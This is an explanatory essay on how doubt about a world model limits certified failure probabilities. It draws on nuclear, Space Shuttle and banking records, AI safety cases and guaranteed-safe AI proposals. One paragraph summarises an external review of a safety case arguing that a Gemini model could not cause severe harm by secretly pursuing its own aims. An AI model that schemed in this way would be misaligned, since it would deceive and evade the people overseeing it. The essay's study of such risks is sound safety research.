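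An engineer can layer certificates in the same way. For the platform, B = x⁶ gives a bound of 1.2 × 10^−7 but relies on the tails of the noise, while B = x² gives 0.01 and relies only on the mean and variance. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that the mean or variance is worse than assumed, and a 1 percent chance that both are fine but the tails are too heavy. If the engineer counts failure as certain whenever a certificate's assumptions are false, either certificate alone gives a total of about 0.011. Together they give

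1.2 × 10^−7 + 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011,

because the looser certificate still limits the damage when only the tails are wrong.

### If a wrong model counts as certain failure

The probability of failure given a wrong model is usually the hardest figure to estimate. A cautious assessor can set it to 1. Bishop and colleagues show what this implies for an expert with limited confidence in a claim, and their approach is now known as conservative Bayesian inference.

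The question came from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Experts could not agree that its protection software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times the reactor had to shut down. Some seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident the failure rate was below one in 10,000, they could safely treat it as certain to be below one in 1,000.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and won't say anything more precise. The expert's probability of failure on the next demand is the average of the possible failure probabilities, weighted by the expert's belief in each. We can find its largest possible value in three steps.

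1. A belief of 1 − x is spread somewhere between 0 and y. The average is highest if all of it is at y.
2. The remaining belief of x is spread between y and 1. The average is highest if all of it is at 1.
3. The average is then (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy.

With x = 0.001 and y = 0.0001, this is 0.0010999, so 99.9 percent confidence in a failure probability of one in 10,000 supports a bound of only about one in 900. To justify a bound of 10^−3 from a belief in 10^−4, the expert would need 99.91 percent confidence. The result is never below x, so 99.9 percent confidence in a certified 10^−9 still supports a bound of only one in 1,000.

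Bishop and colleagues consider this too pessimistic to be useful on its own. But a system that always fails cannot pass a single test, so the worst case changes as soon as there is evidence. After n demands without a failure, the most harmful place for the doubtful belief is a failure probability about 1/n above y, which is high enough to matter and low enough to have escaped notice. The bound then comes to roughly

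y + x/(2.7n).

In their example, the expert has 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. The result also depends on whether the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults at all:

| Demands without failure | No belief in a faultless system | 50% belief | 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 | 0.00040 |
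| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 |

Without any belief in a faultless system, no amount of testing brings the bound below 0.0005.

Real runs can thus replace a guess about what happens when the model fails. In the example with a certified 10^−9 and a doubt of 0.001, the total of 10^−5 depended on a guessed failure probability of 0.01. After 37 runs without a failure, the bound is also about 10^−5, with no need for that guess. After 41,000 such runs, it is about 10^−8, which testing alone would take 300 million runs to show with 95 percent confidence. This reduction in runs comes almost entirely from the engineer's prior confidence in the model. If that confidence were 90 percent instead of 99.9, the 10^−8 bound would take four million runs.

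The method assumes that the tests resemble real use, that someone notices every failure, and that the failure probability stays the same. It usually also assumes that demands are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) replaces the independence assumption with a cautious bound, because ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic.

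The bound also applies only to a single demand. For 1,000 demands with x = 0.001 and y = 0.0001, treating 0.0011 as the failure probability of each would give a 67 percent chance of at least one failure. The correct worst case before testing is 9.6 percent, because the doubt counts only once, as with the floor that may be tilted throughout a run. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the worst-case prior changes with the number of future demands.

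Developers can also collect the evidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping. Deployment starts small to limit early risk and grows as failure-free driving tightens the cautious prediction for the next stage.

### When proof and testing can be multiplied

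A backup component can reduce the total much faster if the engineer may multiply two small probabilities. Multiplying them is usually a mistake because a demand that is hard for one component is often hard for the other, as with separately written versions of a program. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplication is valid. The system has a complex main component A and a simple backup B, either of which can bring it to a safe state. B is so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning that it will never fail in operation.

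Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is not perfect.

1. The system can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. To be cautious, count an imperfect B as failing whenever A does.
2. Imperfection is a fixed property of B, the same for every demand. If pA and pB are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand.
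3. The probability of system failure is therefore at most pA × pB.

Random testing can establish pA down to about 10^−4. Proof and design analysis can support a small pB, and Littlewood and Rushby consider pB values between 10^−2 and 10^−4 credible.

A probabilistic certificate for B doesn't qualify, because a component that fails one time in a million is not perfect, and it may fail exactly when A does. The proof has to show that B never fails, like the earlier proof for a platform whose disturbances never exceed 0.05. Even then, pB has to include doubt about the specification and the model.

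Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continue this work in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, for a backup that is only "quasi-perfect". Littlewood and Rushby use a separate probability, C, for everything that could defeat both components, so the total is about C + pA × pB. With C at 10^−5, pA at 10^−3 and pB at 10^−2, the total is 2 × 10^−5. Making pA and pB each ten times smaller would reduce the total by only almost half, to just over 10^−5.

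If the platform's controller and its emergency brake read the same position sensor, a sensor fault belongs in C. So does an error in a world model that both designs depend on. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2005 incident in which two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel in flight. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those two was still calculating correctly but could not send its commands to the pumps.

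A related result requires no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that pA is below 10^−4, and 90 percent confident that pB is, can be 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10^−8. But putting the remaining 15 percent doubt and the 10^−8 bound into x + y − xy gives a bound of 0.15 on the probability of failure on the next demand.

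### Where the probability of a wrong model comes from

Ord and colleagues say that a sound argument needs an adequate background theory, a model that applies the theory adequately to the case, and correct calculations. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, they look at hospitals, where 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a dose error even though lives depend on getting the dose right. They conclude that an error rate of one in 1,000 per simple calculation is not unreasonable for risk analysts.

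A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of that risk from a certificate but does not address the other two parts. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

No table lists failure rates for world models. To estimate the probability that a model is wrong, an engineer can start from retractions, historical failure records or expert judgement, but these sources mix careful and careless work on other subjects. The figure for a particular model therefore remains a judgement, though it is easier to examine if the formula is used in reverse, as for the collider. If the limit on the probability of failure is 10^−6 and a wrong model would lead to failure one time in 100, the probability that the model is wrong must be below 10^−4. Reviewers can then ask whether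 anyone has good grounds for that much confidence in the model.

This judgement may be wrong too, and doubting it seems to lead to an endless series of further doubts. Ord and colleagues apply the objection to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that their method is mistaken and that people should take a report's 10^−9 at face value. If there is a 10 percent chance that their method is right and it gives 10^−6, the weighted average is still about 10^−7, a hundred times the report's figure.

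The same averaging handles doubt about any input. If an engineer puts the probability of a wrong model at 0.001 but sees a 1 percent chance that it is really 0.5, the average is about 0.006. Further layers of doubt can change this number, but each leaves a single average between 0 and 1, so adding layers creates no mathematical problem. However, the average depends heavily on the most pessimistic possibilities the engineer takes seriously, and no theorem determines which those should be.

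Doubt about the model may lower an estimate near one half as often as it raises it, but it should usually raise an estimate of 10^−9, because almost any other value is higher. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. The risks don't cancel for a powerful AI system if there are plausible mechanisms for harm and leaving it switched off is safer.

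### Probabilities that stay inside the model

A more basic objection is that there may be no meaningful probability to put on a wrong model. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" for a hypothetical world in which people test simulations against other simulations and know every imperfection of their models. They argue that frequencies in model-land are not automatically probabilities in the real world. A model cannot simulate an event that involves something it leaves out. If such an event turns out to matter, they call it a Big Surprise, and it invalidates the model's probabilities instead of updating them.

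Thompson and Smith also distinguish uncertainty about numbers from uncertainty about equations. An engineer who doesn't know the platform's noise level can put a probability distribution on it. But a model's structure is a function, and they see no clear way to put a relevant distribution on all the functions it might be. In complex nonlinear systems, slightly wrong equations can eventually make a forecast badly wrong even if it starts from exactly the right state. They call this the Hawkmoth Effect. It doesn't affect the platform, because the controller keeps shrinking small differences.

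The objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. In what Thompson and Smith call weather-like tasks, the same model makes hundreds of forecasts, and people can count how often it is wrong. In climate-like tasks, the outcome comes too late or only once, so experts have to judge how far to trust the model. The first deployment of a much more capable AI system looks climate-like, at least for its worst failures.

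But Thompson and Smith praise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for stating a number that allows for doubt about its models. Ninety percent of its climate models' results for the global temperature in 2100 fell within a certain range, but its experts gave the real temperature only about a two-thirds chance of falling there. That raised the probability of a temperature outside the range from 10 percent to about a third. Thompson and Smith also argue that anyone who presents a model's output as a real-world probability is implicitly judging the model's structure to be perfect.

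The best reply to the objection is that an engineer who leaves out the probability of a wrong model has in effect set it to zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable when a choice cannot be put off and doing nothing is one of the options.

A rough estimate can be good enough for some conclusions but not others. If the estimate of 10^−5 in the opening example could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the total lies between about 10^−7 and 10^−3. The certified 10^−9 is negligible throughout that range, so the advice to work on the model still stands. But we can't tell from the estimate whether the system meets a limit of 10^−6.

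### Confidence in AI safety cases

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. A safety case could include a world model and a certificate. Most claims in current cases are about people, organisations and test results, and an assessor who wants a number has to estimate confidence in each claim.

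Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Its claim is that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. To do this, the developer must detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the system down within one more. Counting the justifications that link claims and evidence, the fragment has seven components.

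For illustration, they assigned probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the evidence for the three steps, and assigned values to the justifications as well. Multiplying all the values gave a confidence of about 0.2. Adding up the doubts instead gave more than 1, so the lower bound on confidence was zero. To reach 95 percent confidence in the fragment by either method, each component would need about 99.3 percent.

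Even 95 percent confidence is weak support for a claim that the probability of harm is small. The formula x + y − xy then gives a worst-case probability of harm of at least 0.05, however small the claimed probability is. Reducing the total doubt to one in 10,000 would require a doubt of at most about one in 70,000 for each of the seven components.

Multiplication also assumes that the components are independent, although the same team may carry out all three steps on the same budget. Adding the doubts together avoids this assumption and is more pessimistic. With either method, each further claim lowers the total confidence, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one that doesn't state its assumptions. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are hard to get, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case.

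One proposal is to estimate the individual probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, using language models as the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they may still be inaccurate because the models could all make the same mistakes.

Their example also has a problem that better estimation won't solve. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can test a system for attacks that nobody has yet imagined. If the monitoring is in doubt, somebody has to assess the risk that it will miss such an attack, which is difficult for the same reason. They suggest relying more on resilience, so that the consequences stay tolerable when monitoring fails.

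Scoring confidence in an assurance case takes longer as the case grows. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that an argument with about 350 parts takes 13 to 26 hours to score, depending on the method, assuming an average of five minutes for each piece of evidence. If all 350 parts were necessary and the doubts about them added up, 95 percent confidence in the whole argument would require 99.986 percent confidence in each part, and five minutes is very little time to justify that.

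Reviewers may learn more by looking for ways the model could be wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument assumed that this would require stealth on par with the most skilled humans. The reviewers pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Two of them also used a formal measure of how strongly the evidence supported each claim. They found the exercise valuable, but its outputs were not directly useful.

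*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to do a similar search before deployment, by listing the idealisations and simplifications in the safety case and showing that each is "true enough" for the decision. In terms of the two-part formula, the developer is arguing, one assumption at a time, that the model holds.

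Instead of assigning probabilities, some assessors count how many of the listed doubts they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes such a score, written as "x out of y". The score avoids invented precision, but it cannot be used in the formula, and a team can improve it by listing fewer doubts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe effects.

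## What happened when modelled failure probabilities met experience?

The record of earlier models can also help in judging how much to doubt a new one. Spaceflight, nuclear power and banking have relied on modelled failure probabilities for decades, long enough to compare some of them with actual failures. Most of these figures came from probabilistic risk assessment rather than certificates. In such an assessment, analysts list the ways a system can fail, estimate how likely each contributing fault is, and combine the estimates into a total. Like a certificate, an assessment depends on its model, and the total leaves out any kind of failure that nobody listed.

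### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch and its crew of seven died. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

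Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for mature rockets and that a rate as low as 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

Near misses also contradicted the low figure. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights, in one case to a third of a seal's radius. Seals failed in tests only when the erosion reached a full radius, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion showed that they did not fully understand what was happening. NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the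 measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collect several other predictions, and NASA made a much larger assessment in 2009:

| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Early analysis by Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
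| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| Early analysis by Weatherwax | 1 in 35 |
| Limited assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Assessment of 2009 | 1 in 85 |
| *Record: 2 losses in 135 flights* | *1 in 68* |

Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, give the 2009 failure probability a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59 and point out how well it agrees with the flight history. That agreement is weak evidence of how well the method predicts, because they made the assessment after both shuttle accidents and included the causes of both in the model.

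A better test is to ask what a careful assessment would have found beforehand. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used the late model to recalculate the risk of earlier flights, and put the risk of the first at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then removed from these estimates what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They conclude that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. Unknown or underrated dangers therefore account for a factor of about five in management's error. The remaining factor of more than a thousand came from disregarding evidence NASA already had.

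The second loss came in 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured Columbia's wing. A few years earlier, NASA had stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a workplace safety directive. Much more debris then unexpectedly struck the Shuttle during launch, and according to Benjamin and colleagues, the total risk rose by about 80 percent. Any risk assessment made before the change was therefore out of date.

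### How much two losses can show

If every flight carried the same risk, two losses in 135 flights give a 95 percent confidence interval for that risk of 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The chance of two or more losses would be only 2.5 percent at the lower risk, as would the chance of two or fewer at the higher risk.

This interval is too wide to distinguish between 1 in 234 and 1 in 35. The record does rule out management's figure of 1 in 100,000. At that risk, two or more losses in 135 flights would occur in only about one in 1.1 million such programmes. Even at a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more losses would be below 1 percent.

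The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and later dropped in steps, mostly after accidents had exposed their causes. NASA completed its first 24 flights without a loss, which had only a 12 percent chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 12 on each flight. Either NASA was lucky or the late model exaggerates the early risk, and we can't tell which from the record.

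A single accident may not be enough to overturn confidence in a low failure probability. Suppose that before Challenger an official had 99.9 percent confidence that the probability of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, and 0.1 percent confidence that it was 1 in 100. A loss on the 25th flight, after 24 successes, is 786 times as likely if the probability is 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule, the official should still have had 56 percent confidence in 1 in 100,000 after the accident. The complete shuttle record, with both losses, lowers that confidence to 0.4 percent.

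Investigators didn't have to wait for a second loss, because they could examine the cause of the first. Finding a damaged seal with a history of erosion discredited the model behind the low failure estimate far sooner than counting losses would have.

Famous failures are also a biased sample. If 4,000 launch programmes each had a true risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, on average one would lose a vehicle within its first 25 flights, and people would write reports about that one. This selection effect can't explain the Shuttle case, because the Shuttle was prominent before it failed and wasn't one of thousands of similar programmes. But it is a reason not to use a handful of disasters to estimate how often modelled probabilities are wrong in general.

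### Counting core melts

Nuclear engineers state accident risk per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first modern assessment of this kind, put the chance of a core melt in an American commercial reactor at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

How the accident record compares with the modelled probabilities depends on what one counts. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists three significant accidents at power plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten by including experimental and research reactors.

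| What counts as one event | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident at a power plant, latest total | 3 | over 20,000 | below 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, about a decade earlier | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| A damaged power reactor | 5 | about 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Any core melt, including research reactors | 10 | about 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

Whether the record refutes the 1975 figure depends a good deal on whether we count three accidents or five melted cores. At a risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.75 core melts over 15,000 reactor-years. The chance of three or more is then 4 percent, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The chance of five or more is 0.1 percent if the events are independent. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so three is the better count for testing the model, though five is better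 for estimating how many reactors will melt. The prediction also concerned American reactors, and only one of the three accidents happened in the United States.

Benjamin and colleagues trace the excess to what the study left out. At Three Mile Island, poor control room instruments misled the operators, a possibility the study did not cover. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that no risk analysis covered at the time. Only Fukushima came from a recognised kind of danger, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's prediction. On this reading, the study was about right for the risks it modelled, and the risks it left out raised the total to about four times its prediction. However, one accident is very weak evidence that the study was right about the risks it modelled. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concludes that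 the frequencies of nuclear events with more than a billion dollars of damage are underestimated by about a factor of 100.

Modern assessments usually give lower figures than the 1975 study, which makes them even harder to test against the record. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven Japanese reactors with American ones of the same generation. For accidents that start inside the plant during normal operation, excluding internal flooding, the average Japanese figure is 2.5 in a million per reactor-year, about a tenth of the American one. Extra safety equipment explains perhaps a factor of two. Much of the rest seems to come from the data and the modelling, including failure rates for pumps and generators that are up to ten times lower in the Japanese data. Narukawa and colleagues conclude that the low figures do not directly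 measure safety.

These eleven reactors can be expected to have one such accident every 36,000 years if the Japanese average is correct, or every 3,800 years if the American average applies to them. Both intervals are too long to settle by waiting for accidents which country's figures are right.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

Banks can check their modelled probabilities against results every day. Their usual measure of market risk is value at risk, a loss that they should exceed with only a small probability, such as 1 percent on any one day. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compares the value-at-risk estimates of five large American banks with their actual daily results. Before June 2007, the banks' losses almost never exceeded the estimates. During the financial crisis that followed, losses exceeded them on 2.7 to 4 percent of days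 at three of the banks, and on 5 and 10 percent at the other two.

Over the whole period, the rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1 percent. An auditor who looked only at the average would have approved the models, even though nearly all the excess losses came close together, when they did the most harm. A probability that is right on average can still be far too high in calm times and far too low in a crisis.

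The banks estimated their limits from the past one to five years of market data. When losses jumped in 2007, the limits took months to reflect them. *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009) argues that the preceding decade had been unusually calm. Over the long run, British economic growth had varied four times as much as it did in those years, and unemployment five times as much. Haldane, then at the Bank of England, also recalls a meeting where officials asked why banks tested themselves only against mild shocks. One participant explained that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe one.

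In August 2007, during the financial crisis, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculate that under a normal distribution a loss that large happens on one day in about 10^135 years. They dismiss the defence that real losses have heavier tails, because moving the decimal point in that figure a hundred places would make no practical difference.

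A heavy-tailed distribution does not easily explain losses of 25 standard deviations "several days in a row". Under the Student t distribution from the earlier example, one such loss happens about once in 300 years, but two on consecutive days would happen only about once in 22 million years if the days were independent. It is far more likely that the standard deviation had changed, and that the bank was still measuring losses against one from a calmer market.

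### A racing car and its reflections

In the Shuttle, nuclear and banking cases, people estimated a probability, but Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested something closer to a certificate. They trained neural networks to steer a small racing car along a hallway using lidar, which measures distances with lasers. A verifier then tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. A successful proof involves no probabilities, because it shows that a crash is impossible in the model.

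Ivanov and colleagues tested twelve controllers on the real car, including seven for which the verifier had succeeded. Each controller drove ten times in a hallway with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A reflective surface can deflect a laser beam, so that the car registers open space where there is a wall.

| Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
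|---|---|---|
| Verified (7) | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Not verified (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| *The same twelve, by training method:* | | |
| TD3 (6) | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| DDPG (6) | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces are covered, but the table supports only part of this. The verified controllers were safe in 91 percent of those runs and the others in 90 percent. With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers did somewhat better than the others, though chance could easily produce that difference. The training method mattered much more. Controllers trained with TD3 crashed far less often with the surfaces uncovered than those trained with DDPG, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

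One verified controller crashed in all ten of its runs with the surfaces uncovered. This result shows, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails at least 74 percent of the time under those conditions. A claim that something never happens is much easier to test than a claim that it is rare. One crash shows that an assumption behind the proof was false, whereas many experiments of this size would not refute a certified failure probability of one in a million.

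Once Ivanov and colleagues knew about the problem, they could reproduce it in simulation. When they removed five laser beams at random near the corner, the controller that had crashed ten times was safe in 24 percent of runs, while two of the TD3 controllers were safe in 75 and 83 percent. The missing part of the model was therefore not hard to describe, but they could not train a controller that coped reliably with the fault.

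### Figures that held up

O'Brien and Szerszen also tested a simpler model of bank losses, which they refitted every day to the previous two years of each bank's results. It predicts larger swings after a day with a large gain or loss. The model did well before the crisis, when losses exceeded its 1 percent limit on 0.9 percent of days. During the crisis, losses exceeded the limit too often, but the excess losses no longer came in clusters because the model adjusted within days.

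This is a weather-like task in Thompson and Smith's sense. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 1 percent happen about 1 percent of the time. A limit with a calibrated 1 percent daily failure probability should fail about ten times in four years of trading, or about 1,000 days. If the true rate is 3 percent, it will fail about 30 times, and the error will be obvious. For a limit that should fail once in a million days, it would take about 40,000 years of trading to expect ten failures.

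Frequent feedback doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. A later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that the banks' own limits became too cautious again after the crisis.

When failures are rare, near misses can provide more frequent feedback. Wheatley and colleagues use precursors, events that would have damaged a reactor core if something else had also gone wrong. They estimate the rate of core damage by adding up the probability that each event would have led to it, then dividing by the number of reactor-years. For example, 20 events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, over 1,000 reactor-years, give a rate of 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year. For American reactors, the estimated rate fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, when the regulator required new equipment and procedures. The recent rate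 supports current assessments of below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

That is the best evidence here that an assessed probability of a rare disaster can be roughly right. It is not fully independent, because the probability for each near miss comes from the same kind of risk model. Wheatley and colleagues also report that the American regulator's models had left out 30 percent of the significant precursors between 2000 and 2010. They warn that the method may miss very rare accidents beyond what the designers planned for.

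Rockets improved in a similar way, but with greater losses. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed. Benjamin and colleagues find that for each vehicle they studied, the chance of a loss halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed the cause of each failure. Thor, the predecessor of the American Delta rocket, failed in five of its first ten launches. Delta's designers replaced the parts that had failed in Thor, so few unexpected faults remained by Delta's first flight.

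Benjamin and colleagues use these records to derive a safety margin for new systems. They recommend adding one to nine times the known risk to allow for unknown risks, and omitting this margin only after at least 125 flights with a stable failure rate. They use a multiple of the known risk because fixing a known danger often removes unknown ones too. Such a multiple is plausible for rockets that fail once in 10 or once in 100 flights. Applying it to a certified failure probability of 10^−9 and reporting 10^−8 would be a mistake, because a smaller certified figure does not reduce doubt about the model.

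## How do guaranteed-safe AI proposals deal with the gap between model and world?

The 1975 reactor study's errors came mostly from what it left out, even though it modeled a machine that engineers had designed. A guaranteed-safe AI system would need a model of everything it might affect, which could include a power grid, a patient or an economy. Proponents expect such models to be imperfect and suggest several ways to deal with that.

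### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one whose quantitative guarantee meets three requirements:

- The specification expresses how much risk society will accept, ideally after public deliberation.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, overapproximates these effects. In other words, it allows everything the world can do, and possibly more.

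The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that approaches the right value as computing time grows.

Only the requirement on the world model concerns the gap between model and world, and no program can check it. The formal definition in the paper's appendix also omits this requirement. There, a system consists of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier, and it qualifies if the verifier's result for that policy and model is in a permissible range. The world model may give a set of distributions for each state and action, so it can express Knightian uncertainty, but the definition doesn't require the real distribution to be in that set.

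If a failure probability of 0.01 is acceptable, the platform satisfies the formal definition even in the world with the push, where it fails more than 70 percent of the time. The informal definition excludes the platform because the model leaves out the push, but only someone who already knew about the push could point that out.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide "if successfully implemented". Success means something different at each level:

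| Level | World model | What must be true for the number to hold in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | There is no modelled number, and test results carry over only if deployment resembles the tests |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator is accurate in every situation the AI system brings about |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed | At least one generated model is right about the harm and has enough weight to affect the result |
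| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts noticed every omission that matters |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws hold in that domain, and the description of the actual system and its surroundings is right |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | The program that runs is the verified one, and the hardware executes it correctly |

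At level 1, a safety argument needs more than good predictions. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that learned models are good at anticipating likely events but often leave out the operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and causal relations that such an argument needs. A model may learn that poor visibility occurs with collisions without learning how the risk changes when visibility worsens or a sensor degrades. For example, if human drivers slow down in fog, a model trained on their journeys may underestimate the danger to a car that does not slow down.

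The level 2 test can show that the generator has missed a theory only if someone has already thought of that theory. Level 3 relies on experts to find what is missing, as the reactor study did, and that was the study's weak point.

Level 4 is the most ambitious. To build a sound abstraction, one groups physical states into coarser ones and proves that the coarse model allows every change that physics allows. Suppose the platform's positions fall into cells 0.1 wide. If the platform can physically move from 0.32 to 0.41, the coarse model must allow a move from the cell 0.3–0.4 to the cell 0.4–0.5. The model may also allow moves that never happen, which loosens the bound but doesn't make it false.

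Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is accurate enough for this within known limits. The specification would then also require the system to stay within those limits. However, the laws of motion are the same on a level floor as on a tilted one, so the engineer cannot prove from physics which floor the platform is standing on. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that researchers cannot deduce from physics alone and have to infer from data. A level 4 model therefore always contains a part that somebody measured or assumed.

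The paper also places handwritten models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems too generous, because an engineer wrote the platform's equation by hand and no proof connects it to physics.

At level 5 the gap nearly disappears, but most useful specifications can no longer be guaranteed. No controller can keep the platform inside the failure line in every possible world, because in some worlds a push is stronger than the motor. The specifications that can still be guaranteed are mostly claims about a program's inputs and outputs, for example that a translated program always gives the same results as the original. Even these guarantees depend on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

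A single system can use world models of different strengths, such as a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. The certified failure probability is then only as trustworthy as the weakest model the proof depends on.

People are usually the hardest part of the world to model. A model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand might be impossible, and an accurate one would amount to a general AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest avoiding the need to predict what people will do by giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. This is the same approach as certifying against a set of models, and it has the same difficulty of deciding how wide the set should be.

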